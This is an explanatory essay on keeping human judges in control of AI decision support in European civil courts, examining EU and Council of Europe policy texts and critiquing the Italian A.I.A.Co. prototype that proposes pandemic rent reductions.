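# Keeping the final decision with the judge: human control over AI decision support in civil courts and its basis in European policy

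## What a civil judge decides, and what human control of software can mean

Decision support in a court is software that gives a judge material for a decision, from search results to a proposed outcome or a draft judgment, without issuing the decision itself. Some European courts use it in civil cases, which are disputes between private parties over matters such as debts, leases and damages. European policy accepts this practice only if a human judge keeps the final decision. The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), a body of serving judges that advises the Council of Europe, surveyed its members for *Moving forward* (2023). They wanted humans to remain responsible for judgments, and AI to support judges rather than replace them.

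What the condition requires in practice depends on which part of the judge's work the software is used for and what the judge still does afterwards. A small invented rent case shows both.

### The steps of a judgment

A tenant rents a flat for €1,000 a month. In December the heating fails, and for four months the tenant holds back €300 a month. The landlord sues for the unpaid €1,200. The tenant replies that a cold flat is worth less than the agreed rent.

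The judge first has to establish the facts: when the heating failed, whether the tenant reported it, and when it worked again. The landlord produces an invoice for a repair at the end of January, and the tenant produces photographs, taken in March, of a thermometer. According to the CCJE's *The quality of judicial decisions* (2008), the judge at this stage deals with objections to the evidence and then considers how much weight each piece deserves. Software can transcribe the hearing or pick out the messages about heating from a long exchange between landlord and tenant. Even that modest help can affect the result, because the judge may never read a message that the software failed to flag.

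Next, the judge determines the law by finding and interpreting the clause in the lease, the rules on defects in rented property and earlier judgments on similar flats. For example, the judge may have to decide whether a rule about homes unfit for their agreed use covers a flat that the tenant kept barely warm with electric heaters. A higher court's earlier ruling on the point binds the judge in common law countries but only offers guidance in civil law countries, which include most of the EU. Judges use search engines and summaries at this stage, and can also use software that proposes an interpretation of the rule.

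The judge then applies the rule to the facts and concludes, for example, that the tenant is entitled to a lower rent because the broken heating was a defect. A program can imitate this step by comparing the case with past ones and predicting the result.

The size of the reduction is often a matter of discretion, meaning that the law leaves the judge a range of permissible answers. A reduction of 20% over four months comes to €800, so the tenant still owes €400. At 30% the tenant owes nothing. If the judge believes the repair invoice and allows 20% for only two months, the tenant owes €800. The CCJE notes that a decision may have to take ethical, social or economic considerations into account as well as legal material, and these tend to matter in choices of this kind. Software can suggest a percentage drawn from earlier judgments, but it would reflect the habits of the judges who wrote them,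 which may not suit this tenant's case.

Last, the judge gives reasons. For the CCJE, these are above all a safeguard against arbitrariness, and they must answer the parties' arguments and let a reader follow how the judge reached the result. In *Causes of Reflection on the Use of AI in Civil Justice*, the Italian legal scholars Amore and Lazzara put reasoning at the centre of judging. They treat deciding and giving reasons as much the same activity, and they object that AI can decide but cannot give reasons.

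Taken literally, that objection is now weak because language models write fluent reasons for almost any outcome, but a better version of it still holds. If the judge decides on €400 and a program writes the justification, the text may answer every argument and still not record why the judge chose €400. An appeal court would then be checking reasoning that nobody had followed. The judge also loses a test of the decision, because a judge who drafts the reasons may find that an outcome that seemed right at the hearing is impossible to justify on paper, and change it.

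### From search results to a draft judgment

The outputs of decision support differ mainly in how much they leave for the judge to work out. Search results, summaries and templates leave the most. Tools that identify relevant evidence in a case file, assess the merits of a claim or predict its outcome leave less. The CCJE expects the evidence tools to speed up fact-finding. A suggested figure, such as a 20% rent reduction, leaves less still because the judge could copy it straight into the order. A complete draft judgment leaves the least, since it needs only a signature.

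Defenders of software-written drafts point out that judges have long worked from drafts written by other people. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, an article on the European approach to AI in courts, compares software with the legal assistants who prepare drafts for many appeal judges. In this comparison, the judge still supplies the social and moral judgment and answers for the result. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a judge can ask an assistant why a precedent is missing and learns over the years where that assistant tends to make mistakes. Whether a judge can do the same with a program depends on how its makers built it and what they disclose.

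Clerical uses of AI carry risks too. Italian court staff have used Microsoft's Copilot for routine work with documents, under rules that require humans to supervise its output. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Copilot included a municipality that does not exist when cataloguing lists of real estate. An error of that kind enters a case as a fact, at the first step of the judgment, so the result can be wrong even if every later step is sound.

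It is hard to know how much of this software is in use. In 2023 the CCJE described AI in the courts as at an early stage and used mostly for administrative tasks, such as dictation, translation and removing names from published judgments. The Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice, known as CEPEJ, keeps a public register of court technology. According to the Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ ΚΑΤΑΓΕΓΡΑΜΜΕΝΕΣ ΑΠΟ ΤΟ ΚΕΝΤΡΟ ΠΟΡΩΝ ΚΥΒΕΡΝΟΔΙΚΑΙΟΣΥΝΗΣ* (2026), on 19 February 2026 that register listed 70 systems under decision support, 37 under document search and review, and 4 under the prediction of outcomes. The register includes other court technology alongside AI, and these counts do not show how many of the 70 decision support systems propose a result or how many judges use them.

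### Approval, review and monitoring

Suppose software has drafted an order requiring the tenant to pay €400. A court can involve a human at several points in the process.

Human control can mean that a judge must approve the order before it takes effect, and can change the figure or discard the draft. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* finds this model throughout European policy on courts. The model's weakness is that a signature does not show whether the judge spent two hours on the file or two minutes on the draft. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) therefore calls oversight meaningful only when the human is actively involved and improves the quality of the decisions, rather than completing a procedural formality.

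The CCJE describes how approval could become a formality. Judges who rely on software to find and weigh evidence may slowly lose the skill of doing it themselves, until the support becomes "the de facto decision". The CCJE worries most about tools that show a judge what other judges usually do. If a program suggests 20% because past judges allowed 20%, and new judges follow the suggestion, their judgments become further evidence for 20%. A judge has approved every order, but the figure no longer depends on anyone's view of a cold flat. The same opinion also mentions a more promising use, in which judges check their own conclusions against the software's assessment, though this requires them to reach those conclusions before seeing it.

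Alternatively, the order can take effect at once and be reviewed by a person afterwards. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) works this way where it permits fully automated decisions, giving the person affected a right to obtain human intervention (Article 22(3)). Deputat (2025), in *Civil Justice in the Age of AI*, a thesis on human involvement in civil courts, points out that the duty arises only after the decision and that the right belongs to natural persons, so a landlord that is a company could not invoke it, though our tenant could. Later review also leaves it to the losing party to notice the error and object to it. Civil courts already rely on parties to do this in the order for payment, a fast procedure in which a creditor obtains an enforceable order if the debtor does not object.

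Under the loosest arrangement, a person only monitors the system. An official might watch the average rent reduction across thousands of orders and stop the software if the figure drifts. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no judge would see in a single file, but it does little for the tenant whose March photographs the program misread. The arrangements can be combined, for example by having a judge approve every order while the justice ministry monitors them all.

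The vocabulary for these arrangements comes largely from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel from companies, universities and civil society that the European Commission set up. In April 2019 it presented *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, with three approaches to oversight. The European Commission's *Creare fiducia nell'intelligenza artificiale antropocentrica* (2019), a policy paper of the same month, gives the definitions:

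- Human-in-the-loop: a human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. For many systems, the definition adds, this is neither possible nor desirable.
- Human-on-the-loop: a human can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors its operation.
- Human-in-command: a human can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it. That may mean not using it at all in some situations, setting how much discretion its users keep, or making sure that someone can override its decisions.

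The group wrote these definitions for AI of every kind, so they fit courts loosely. A judge who must approve each order is in the loop, which is possible in a court because somebody has to sign every judgment anyway. The definition of human-in-command does not specify who the human is. A justice ministry that decides to use a program for rent cases but not for evictions is exercising command, and the judge in the individual case may have had no say in that decision.

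Later writers have also changed the terms. In Deputat's scheme for civil courts, a judge is "in the loop" when software helps analyse the file and draft parts of the decision, and "on the loop" when software drafts the entire decision for the judge to correct and approve. In both cases, the judge gives approval before anything takes effect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reports a different usage, in which the human on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary. A claim that a court keeps its judges "on the loop" is therefore unclear unless the writer explains what the judges do.

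### What "anthropocentric" means

Italian writing on this subject often calls for AI that is *antropocentrica*, the word EU texts use for "human-centric". English translations sometimes render it as "anthropocentric", which suggests to an English reader a doctrine about humanity's place in nature. The European Commission's paper of April 2019 has *antropocentrica* in its Italian title, and its English title is *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The paper describes AI as a tool that serves people and is meant to improve their well-being, not as an end in itself.

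The glossary of the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* defines *IA antropocentrica* in slightly more philosophical terms. It links the approach to fundamental rights and human dignity, and gives humans a unique and inalienable moral status. The definition also includes respect for the natural environment and other living beings, so the word *antropocentrica* does not imply that only humans matter.

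The same adjective has since appeared in the first recital of the EU's AI Act, in the Italian text from the Council of the EU (2024), and in Article 1 of *Italy Law No. 132/2025* (2025), the national statute on AI. Article 1 also requires courts and officials to interpret the statute in line with the AI Act, which is a good reason to read the Italian word in its EU sense.

### Which European texts bind a court

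The texts come from two separate organisations, the EU and the Council of Europe, which is based in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe has 46 member states, including every EU country. All are bound by its European Convention on Human Rights, and Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair trial. Its advisory bodies, the CCJE and CEPEJ, issue opinions and charters that are influential but not legally binding. In February 2026 the CCJE was collecting answers from its members for a new opinion on AI in judicial decision making. The Council of the EU, where ministers of the EU member states adopt laws, is a different body despite its similar name.

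In the EU, the Commission uses a White Paper to set out policy ideas and invite comment. The 2020 White Paper on AI has its own list of forms of oversight, but neither it nor the expert group's guidelines are binding. A proposed regulation is a draft law from the Commission, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU can amend or reject. According to Cirone (2024), the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and the two reached a political agreement in December 2023. The final text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, dates from June 2024 and differs from the 2021 proposal, so it is a mistake to cite the proposal as the law.

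A regulation applies directly in every member state, but its articles and recitals differ in legal force. The articles create rights and duties. The recitals, numbered paragraphs placed before the articles, explain the law's purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own or override an article. The difference is important for judges because Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which EU law subjects to special duties, but the statement that the final decision in court must remain a human activity is in recital 61.

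## A.I.A.Co., an Italian system that proposes rent reductions to a judge

In the invented rent case, the judge had to pick a percentage with little to go on. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at the University of Chieti-Pescara in Italy, built A.I.A.Co. (Artificial Intelligence for contract law Against Covid-19), a program that proposes a percentage. Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies*, describe the prototype and the terms on which they think a court could use it. They call these terms "Judge-centric", meaning that a human judge controls the decision and is responsible for it. They say EU policy on AI requires this, and they expect it to keep the system outside the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions.

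### Commercial rents after the lockdowns

When Italy closed businesses in 2020 to contain Covid-19, many commercial tenants lost their income but still owed rent. Landlords enforced the guarantees behind the leases, asked courts to terminate the contracts for non-payment, or began evictions.

The general rules of the Italian Civil Code mainly help a party who wants to end the lease. A court can terminate a contract if performance has become impossible or excessively burdensome, or if one side has broken it. But a gym owner who expected to reopen needed the premises, and the landlord may have preferred a lower rent to an empty building. Unlike the German and French codes, the Italian code has no express rule providing for renegotiation when circumstances change drastically, and scholars disagree about whether one follows from the general duties of good faith and fairness. Parliament addressed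 only some cases, for example with a rent reduction for sports facilities during the lockdown.

Many judges reduced rents anyway, on one of two grounds. Some held that the landlord had been partly or temporarily unable to provide what the tenant was paying for. Others held that good faith required renegotiation. Courts did not generally accept either ground. The Court of Rome accepted the first in May and July 2020 but rejected it in September, and it also ruled both for and against the second.

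A judge who reduced the rent had to set the amount according to equity, meaning what seemed fair in the circumstances, without a formula. Critics object that nothing guides the judge's choice, so two tenants with the same losses could get very different reductions from two judges. A.I.A.Co. is a response to that objection. It does not address whether a judge may reduce the rent at all. The sample files that Parton and colleagues reproduce do not mention a legal ground for the reduction either, although the amount could depend on it. The length of the closure seems to matter most if the ground is the landlord's failure to provide usable premises, while the parties' finances matter more if it is a duty to renegotiate.

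### Six hundred generated cases

In the full design, software would read the parties' written pleadings and extract the relevant facts. A predictive model would turn the facts into a percentage, and another program would explain the result to the judge. The group built only the predictive model and the program that explains its results. Training software to read legal documents from scratch would have taken too much time and money, so someone has to supply the facts to the prototype.

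A model of this kind learns from examples, and the group generated its own. Its lawyers studied published decisions, consulted a few judges, and chose 25 facts (called "features" in machine learning) that a judge would usually weigh, including the monthly rent, the tenant's loss of income and any state support. A program then generated 600 random combinations of these facts, using frequencies the lawyers had set and rules to keep the cases plausible. For instance, the rent had to be between €500 and €50,000 a month. Each combination became a short document resembling a tenant's pleading.

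In one of them, a tenant named Marco Rossi runs a sports centre in Bari, his only source of income. His rent is €5,600 a month, which makes up 65% of the landlord's income. Over nine months of the pandemic, his own income fell by 85%. He received no income support, but he received a tax credit for 60% of the rent he had paid. He asks the court to reduce the rent for those nine months, according to equity.

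The group sent the documents to 30 judges, who chose from set options of no reduction or a reduction of between 5% and 100%. Their 557 answers are the labels from which the model learned. All but one of the judges sat in the ordinary courts. Parton and colleagues name the 22 who agreed to be named. The panel was narrow, as ten of these 22 worked at the court of Naples, and seven of those ten were still in training. If judges in Naples are more generous to tenants than judges in Milan, the model has learned some of that generosity.

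The documents also left the judges only one step of a judgment, the choice of a figure. Nobody disputed that Rossi's income fell by 85%, no landlord's lawyer argued that the tax credit had already covered most of the loss, and no one had to pay anything as a result of the answer. Parton and colleagues write that the prototype takes account of similar rulings by other judges, but it learned from answers to a questionnaire. Only the version they planned, which would learn from real court files, would take account of such rulings.

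### How the model reaches a percentage

The group's preferred model is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tenant lost more than half their income and whether the rent is above €10,000. During training, the computer searches for the questions that best separate large reductions from small ones. Each chain ends in a small set of similar cases, and the tree predicts the average reduction that the judges chose in those cases. A single tree is unreliable because a few unusual cases can change its questions. A.I.A.Co. therefore averages the predictions of 100 trees, each trained on a different random sample of the cases. Four of the 25 facts had almost no influence in a first round of training, so the group dropped them.

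To test the model, the group divided the labelled cases into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. They measured its accuracy by the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the model's percentage and the judge's, regardless of which is higher. If a judge chose 30% and the model predicted 20%, the error for that case is 0.10.

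The random forest had a mean absolute error of 0.1085, or almost 11 percentage points. On Rossi's rent of €5,600, that is about €608 a month, or nearly €5,500 over nine months. If a judge would have reduced his rent by 30%, or €1,680 a month, a proposal with an average error would reduce it by about €1,072 or €2,288. Some proposals would be further off.

The error is also large relative to the reductions. The model predicts an average reduction of about 18%, so a typical error is three-fifths the size of a typical reduction. If the program proposed the same reduction in every case, regardless of the facts, the best figure would be 15%.

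Whether 11 points is a poor result depends on how far judges differ from one another. If two judges reading Rossi's file would typically differ by 15 points, a program that comes within 11 points of either is doing well, and no program could come much closer. But a second judge would do much better than the program if the typical difference were 3 points. Parton and colleagues could have measured this by sending some of the files to several judges, but they report no such comparison, although the case for the system rests on the claim that judges are inconsistent.

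The group also trained a neural network, which passes the facts through layers of adjustable numbers. It had 46,849 of these numbers, more than 80 for every labelled case, and its error was slightly higher, at 0.1119. A linear model, which gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the results, did about as well as either. A judge could read its whole formula on one page and check Rossi's figure with a calculator.

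A court that cares about human control has good reason to prefer the linear model, because people can read it directly and the forest was not clearly more accurate for commercial rents. Parton and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used a simple, readable model. They chose the forest because they expect to move on to more complex disputes, and they may be right to doubt that a linear model could handle those.

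### Explaining the percentage

The group chose a model that people cannot read directly, so they used a method called SHAP to explain its results. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, here about 18%, and calculates how much each fact in the case moved the result up or down. Because the effect of one fact can depend on the others, SHAP averages each fact's effect over the different orders in which the facts could be added. These contributions always sum to the difference between the average and the prediction in the case.

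In one published example, the system proposes a rent reduction of 40%. An explanation of that figure, using contributions invented here for illustration, might start at 18% and add 14 points for the loss of income, 6 for the lack of state support and 2 for everything else. Across the cases, the tenant's loss of income, the amount of support received and the monthly rent together account for more than 71% of the prediction. The percentage that the tenant asked for is among the least important factors. That could cause trouble in a real dispute, because a civil court generally cannot award more than a party has claimed, so the judge would have to check the proposal against the claim.

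The SHAP explanation can expose some mistakes. If it attributes 14 points to a loss of income that the landlord has disproved, the judge knows that the proposal is too high and roughly by how much. But SHAP only describes the model, so it gives no legal reason why an 85% loss should count for 14 points rather than 10. The only available reason is that judges on the panel tended to choose higher figures in such cases.

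### What the survey measured

The group then surveyed 138 people with a legal background, about two-thirds of whom were judges, lawyers or legal scholars. Each participant read a generated case and the model's proposed reduction, and rated their agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw the three most influential facts according to SHAP and rated their confidence in the proposal again.

Finally, they saw three counterfactuals, each showing the same case with a fact changed and the model's new answer. For Rossi, one might show what the model would propose if his income had fallen by 40% instead of 85%.

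Judges were the most favourable group on every question. Their confidence in the proposal rose markedly after they saw the SHAP explanation, while some other groups hardly changed their ratings. Parton and colleagues interpret this rise as support for their hypothesis that explanations increase people's trust in the proposal. Judges rated the usefulness of counterfactuals at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for all participants and 3.50 for law students.

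The survey supports that hypothesis, but greater trust is useful only if the proposal is good. A helpful explanation should raise a judge's confidence in good proposals and lower it in bad ones. The survey could not test for this because it did not compare good proposals with bad ones. The model's average error is 11 points, so some of its proposals must be far from what a judge would choose. An explanation that cites loss of income, support and rent will sound sensible even for those proposals, because any lawyer would expect to see these facts.

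In a better test, judges would write down their own percentage, see a proposal, and then give a final figure. The researchers would deliberately make some proposals too high or too low, and only half of the judges would see an explanation. If the explanations work, the judges who saw them should reject more of the bad proposals. Later experiments on other tasks have used similar designs, with mixed results for explanations.

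The counterfactuals look more promising than the confidence ratings suggest, because a judge can use them to test the model. If a small rise in Rossi's rent changed the proposed reduction by 10 points, the judge would have reason to distrust it. But the survey recorded only whether people thought counterfactuals would be useful, and nobody had to use them to catch an error.

### The argument for a second opinion

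Parton and colleagues say that the proposed percentage must be only a "second opinion". They accept that the software may be biased and cannot follow historical, social or political change, so a judge has to reread and correct what it proposes. They add that judges are biased too, and decide these cases without fixed parameters. In their view, the judge and the software together can make up for each other's limits.

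The model averages the habits of its panel, so it can show a judge that a 60% rent reduction is far above what colleagues would choose. However, it cannot reveal a habit that the whole panel shares. If all 30 judges gave too little weight to landlords who live off the rent, the proposal would repeat the mistake and reassure a judge who has the same habit.

To serve as a second opinion, the program's figure must also come after the judge has formed a view. In the procedure that Parton and colleagues describe, the judge begins with the program's suggestion and corrects it. A judge who sees 18% before thinking about Rossi's case may settle on 20%, when the same judge working alone would have reached 30%. The difference is €560 a month, and nothing in the file would show that the program had caused it. A.I.A.Co. could require the judge to enter a figure before it displays its own, which is the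 safer order that the CCJE suggested, but Parton and colleagues describe no such step.

The paper calls the second-opinion view dominant, but the only work it cites for this is about an algorithm that profiled job seekers in Austria. Research on an employment office is weak evidence of how judges behave when a program gives them a number.

### Testing the safeguards

The first protection is that use would be voluntary. Parton and colleagues write that they do not intend "at the present" to make the system mandatory, and a judge who disagrees with its assumptions could ignore it. This fully protects a judge who never opens the program. For other judges, it conflicts somewhat with the faster proceedings that Parton and colleagues also expect, because the program saves more time when a judge accepts its figure than when the judge works one out independently. A judge with a long backlog would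 feel that difference even if use stayed voluntary. Parton and colleagues also want the parties to be able to examine the system beforehand, but they set out no procedure by which a tenant or landlord could refuse its use.

They point to the *Tabelle di Milano*, or Milan tables, as a model for the judge's freedom to depart from the proposal. A working group at the Milan court drew up these tables for compensating harm other than financial loss, such as pain and suffering, and courts throughout Italy use them. A judge can adapt the amount to the case but must justify doing so.

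The comparison partly supports the argument, since Italian judges already work with suggested figures and a shared starting point can make awards more predictable. It also shows how a suggestion gains authority. One court's working group produced the tables, and their use spread across the country. A judge who follows the usual figure has less to explain than one who departs from it, so following it is easier even though departure is always allowed. The tables are also easier to challenge than a random forest. A lawyer can look up the entry, check the assumptions behind it and argue that the client's injury is different. To challenge A.I.A.Co.'s 18% in the same way, the lawyer would need the model, the right inputs and some understanding of SHAP.

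Parton and colleagues keep the judge's duty to give reasons and state that neither the open code nor the explanations can replace it. This is their most valuable safeguard, because it obliges the judge to connect the figure to Rossi's case in words the parties can understand. Its weakness is that the same reasons can support different equitable figures. A judge who has simply accepted 18% can write that the tenant lost 85% of his income, that he received a tax credit and that the landlord depends on the rent. These facts are true and relevant, but they would support 25% equally well. An appeal court reading those reasons could not tell whether the judge had weighed the facts or copied the number.

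The group promised to publish all its code, models and training data. An expert could then rerun Rossi's case, discover that someone had entered the wrong rent, or examine how the panel's answers differed. Parton and colleagues acknowledge that code alone does not explain a proposal, so they added SHAP. Cost limits such checks in practice, because Rossi's average error over nine months is less than €5,500 and an expert's fee could use up much of that.

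If a judge bases a judgment on the proposal, the losing party can still appeal in the ordinary way. An appeal can correct a clear mistake, such as a misread income figure, but it is a weak check on a percentage that falls within the range a judge may choose. It would be weaker still if the appeal judges consulted the same program, since a second matching proposal from it would add no information. Parties who use A.I.A.Co. to negotiate outside court have a simpler protection, because either of them can reject the result and go to a judge.

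Parton and colleagues cast some doubt on this in their conclusion. They write that the framework has the potential to "entrust the decision of concrete issues to AI systems", and they count this as a difference from other Italian projects in Brescia, Pisa and Bologna. In the next paragraph they insist that the decision must remain Judge-centric. The two passages can be reconciled if the first is read as describing the output, a finished answer to a concrete question. Even on that reading, a court could show the 18% to a judge or put it straight into an order without any change to the program's code. A.I.A.Co. is Judge-centric only through the rules and habits of the court that uses it, and the prototype has no feature that would make a judge think about the case first.

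### What became of the project

The Italian Ministry of University selected the project in April 2021 for an initial grant, which paid for the prototype. On 10 December 2022 the ministry's reviewers were still deciding whether to fund the second phase. A month earlier, the group had presented its work in Brussels at a conference on computational law. The programme from COHUBICOL (2022), the research project behind the conference, lists a formal reply by Caroline Cauffman. Parton, Angelone and colleagues (2024), in the University of Chieti-Pescara's repository, is a published version under the same title. Its abstract still describes a framework to assist judges and parties, and mentions no use in court.

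The 2022 paper reports no trial of the system in court either, although almost all the judges the group contacted were interested in trying it in their own offices. The group hopes for shorter proceedings, more uniform judgments and more settlements, but these are predictions. The prediction about settlements is perhaps the most plausible, because a landlord and tenant who both expect a court to order a reduction near 18% have less to dispute, and they can use the figure without any judge relying on it.

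Parton and colleagues call the lack of text extraction the prototype's most severe limitation. They planned to train an extraction tool on files from Italy's electronic civil court system, after removing personal details, and the SHAP results suggested that it would need to find fewer than ten important facts. Language models have since made such a tool much easier to build, but the judge would have to check the extracted facts as well as the proposed reduction. If the software read Rossi's 85% loss of income as 58%, the model would produce a percentage that was reasonable for the wrong figure, and the SHAP explanation would accurately show how the model reached it. To notice the error, the judge would have to go back to the pleadings and do the reading that the software was supposed to save.

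A reviewer of the paper raised a more basic objection, that exceptional events seem a poor subject for a method that predicts from past cases. Parton and colleagues reply that they are only proposing a fair adjustment after the event, not trying to predict the event itself, and they leave the rest to future research. This reply is reasonable for the pandemic, because the lockdowns hit thousands of leases in similar ways and one set of labelled cases could serve many disputes. It is less convincing for the next emergency, because a flood that destroys a shop's stock, or a jump in energy prices that ruins a bakery with plenty of customers, would raise questions that the 30 judges never considered. The group also suggests extending the system to maintenance after divorce, where the relevant facts would differ again and the judges' answers about rent would be of no use.

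## The Commission's 2020 White Paper

The group behind A.I.A.Co. holds that EU policy requires the judge to control the decision. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the policy paper of 19 February 2020 that prepared the way for an EU law on AI, does not contain that requirement. The Commission proposed human oversight for high-risk AI in general and mentioned courts briefly, but did not specify who must decide a case. The explicit rule about judges comes from two other EU documents, both from the last three months of 2020.

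### From ethics guidelines to a planned law

The White Paper continued two years of policy on "human-centric" AI. In April 2018 the Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a strategy to strengthen European industry, prepare for social and economic change, and provide a suitable ethical and legal framework. The Finnish legal scholar Riikka Koulu finds in *Human Control over Automation* (2020) that the strategy treated a lack of trust and accountability as the main problems with AI. In April 2019 the Commission's expert group listed human agency and oversight first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The Commission welcomed the list in a communication that month, but companies remained free to ignore it.

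More than 350 organisations tested the expert group's checklist. According to the European Commission's summary of their feedback, existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The White Paper therefore proposed to make oversight a legal duty. The EDPS (2020) replied in an opinion of June 2020 that Article 22 of the GDPR already dealt with oversight. Article 22 does so only for decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does little for a party whose judge has genuinely considered a program's advice and then followed it.

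The Commission also replaced the expert group's three approaches (human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command) with four practical forms of oversight. None of the four includes the choice not to use AI at all in a given situation, which was part of human-in-command, although the Commission did not present them as a complete list. The omission fits the White Paper's enthusiasm for AI elsewhere. The Commission calls it essential that public services "rapidly begin to deploy" AI, and the EDPS objected that this seemed to presume AI was the right tool whatever the task and the risks.

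### Two tests for high risk

The new duties would apply only to high-risk AI. To count as high-risk, an application would normally have to be used both in a sector where significant risks are to be expected and in a way that makes such risks likely. The law would list the sectors exhaustively. The European Commission illustrates the need for both conditions with a hospital's appointment system. Healthcare may well be a risky sector, but a fault in that system will not normally justify legislation.

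Courts appear in the sector test only in a footnote. The main text gives healthcare, transport, energy and "parts of the public sector" as examples, and footnote 50 adds that the public sector "could include areas like asylum, migration, border controls and judiciary", as well as social security and employment services. Elsewhere in the White Paper, the Commission names law enforcement and the judiciary as areas where AI may affect citizens' rights most directly, and it lists the right to a fair trial among the rights at risk. The Commission plainly had courts in mind but had not committed to including them in the list of sectors.

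Suppose the law had listed them. A garage sues a customer for an unpaid repair bill of €2,000, and the court's software proposes that the customer pay €1,400. This would probably meet the test of use, because the Commission counts legal or similarly significant effects on the rights of "an individual or a company". The test covers companies such as the garage, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR. Software that only books a courtroom would fail the test, like the hospital's appointment system. A search engine that ranks precedents is harder to classify. It has no legal effect of its own, but a judge who never sees the one precedent that favours the customer may award the full €2,000.

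Under the sector test, the same software would not count as high-risk if the garage and the customer used it to negotiate before anyone sued, because it would no longer be used in the judiciary. It would still propose €1,400, and the customer might well pay. The Commission allowed for exceptional uses that would be high-risk in any sector, but its examples were recruitment, decisions affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance, none of which covers this customer's case.

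The EDPS's sensible remedy was to treat a risky sector as a sign that someone must assess the application, instead of as a condition for regulating it. It also wanted the assessment to cover due process and the rule of law as well as the effect on the people involved. This broader scope is important for courts because some harm is hard to see in a single case. Proposals that are €50 too high would cost each customer little, but across thousands of repair disputes they would change how courts apply the law. The EDPS also criticised the Commission's approach as "all or nothing". The GDPR imposes some duties on all processing of personal data and adds more as the risk rises, while none of the White Paper's new duties would apply below the threshold.

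In *Comments on White Paper on AI (EC)*, Mireille Hildebrandt, a Brussels professor of law and technology, argued that many low risks can add up, particularly for the least advantaged. A customer without a lawyer might rely on a machine translation of the garage's claim, a chatbot's account of the deadline and an automatic summary of the defence. Each may look harmless but can leave out something the customer needed. Hildebrandt would regulate all automated systems that significantly affect people, including those that follow hand-written rules, and align the law's scope with Article 22 of the GDPR. Copying that scope exactly would be a mistake for courts, because the word "solely" in Article 22 could exclude software that only advises a judge.

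The Commission defended a high threshold as proportionate. It did not want to overburden small companies, and existing law would still apply to AI below the threshold. This argument is weaker for courts, because a justice ministry is not a small company and the customer in the repair case cannot take the dispute to another court. The White Paper itself counts effects that people cannot reasonably avoid as a sign of high risk.

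### Four forms of oversight in a civil claim

The European Commission wanted high-risk AI to have "appropriate" human involvement, with the type and degree depending on the system's intended use and its effects on people. It described four forms that this oversight "could" take. Its examples come from outside the courts, but each has an equivalent in the garage's claim.

Under the strictest form of oversight, the output has no effect until a human has reviewed and validated it. The Commission's example is the refusal of social security benefits, a decision that "may be taken by a human only". In the repair case, the €1,400 would remain a draft until someone approved it. The text requires only "a human", so that person could be a court clerk rather than a judge. The example also concerns only refusals, which suggests that a computer might safely grant benefits by itself. A civil claim has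 no equally safe outcome, because any reduction in the customer's bill is a loss for the garage. A court that adopted this form would therefore need human approval for every result.

The White Paper also allows an AI system's output to take effect immediately if a human can review it later, and gives a refused credit card application as an example. An applicant who is refused a card is no worse off than before and can try another bank. But the customer who must pay €1,400 immediately may lose the money from a bank account before any judge looks at the file. A government could even argue that the ordinary right of appeal already provides the human review.

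The third form is monitoring, with the power to intervene and switch the system off. The White Paper gives the example of a stop button in a driverless car, for use when a human sees that the car is not operating safely. A passenger can see a car drifting towards a wall, but an official monitoring court software would not know when to press the button, because a wrong order for €1,400 looks just like a right one until somebody reads the invoice. Stopping the software would also not undo the orders it had already issued. And if the official worked for the justice ministry, the government could interrupt pending cases, which would threaten judicial independence.

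Finally, designers can build limits into the system. A driverless car might stop when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable, or always keep a certain distance from the vehicle in front. Court software could similarly pass a file to a judge without proposing an amount if the claim exceeds €5,000 or the customer disputes the repair. This could usefully supplement approval by a judge, but it works only if the program detects the condition. Checking the value of a claim is easy, but a customer who writes that "the noise is still there" may or may not be disputing the repair. If the program misses a dispute, no human will see the file, because the only human oversight came from the designer, long before the dispute began.

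Only validation beforehand guarantees that a person has considered the result before it binds anyone, but the Commission did not say that courts must use it. One can argue that they should, because the Commission tied the degree of oversight to the effects on the people concerned. A judgment is closer to a refusal of benefits than to a refusal of a credit card, since the state rules on someone's rights when it gives a judgment or refuses benefits. This is a reasonable inference from the White Paper, but a government that preferred later review for small claims could cite the same page.

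### Where the rule about judges appears

The explicit rule came in October, in the Council of the European Union's *Access to Justice* (2020), a set of conclusions on digital courts. The document contains the sentence "A court decision must always be made by a human being" and adds that courts cannot delegate the decision to an AI tool. The agreed text is dated 8 October, and the Council adopted it on 13 October, according to Wahl's *Council Conclusions on Digitalisation in Relation to Access of Justice* (2020). Such conclusions record a common position of the member states' governments and do not bind courts.

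The governments expected AI to speed up proceedings and make judgments more consistent, and they mentioned tools that estimate a claim's chances of success. But they objected to handing the decision over to AI. They also asked for AI systems for courts to be checked before use, and suggested banning automation that would make judicial decision-making opaque.

In a footnote to the White Paper, the Commission wrote only that the risky parts of the public sector "could include" the judiciary. The Council of the European Union overstated this when it supported "the Commission's view" that the judiciary is a sector where significant risks can be expected.

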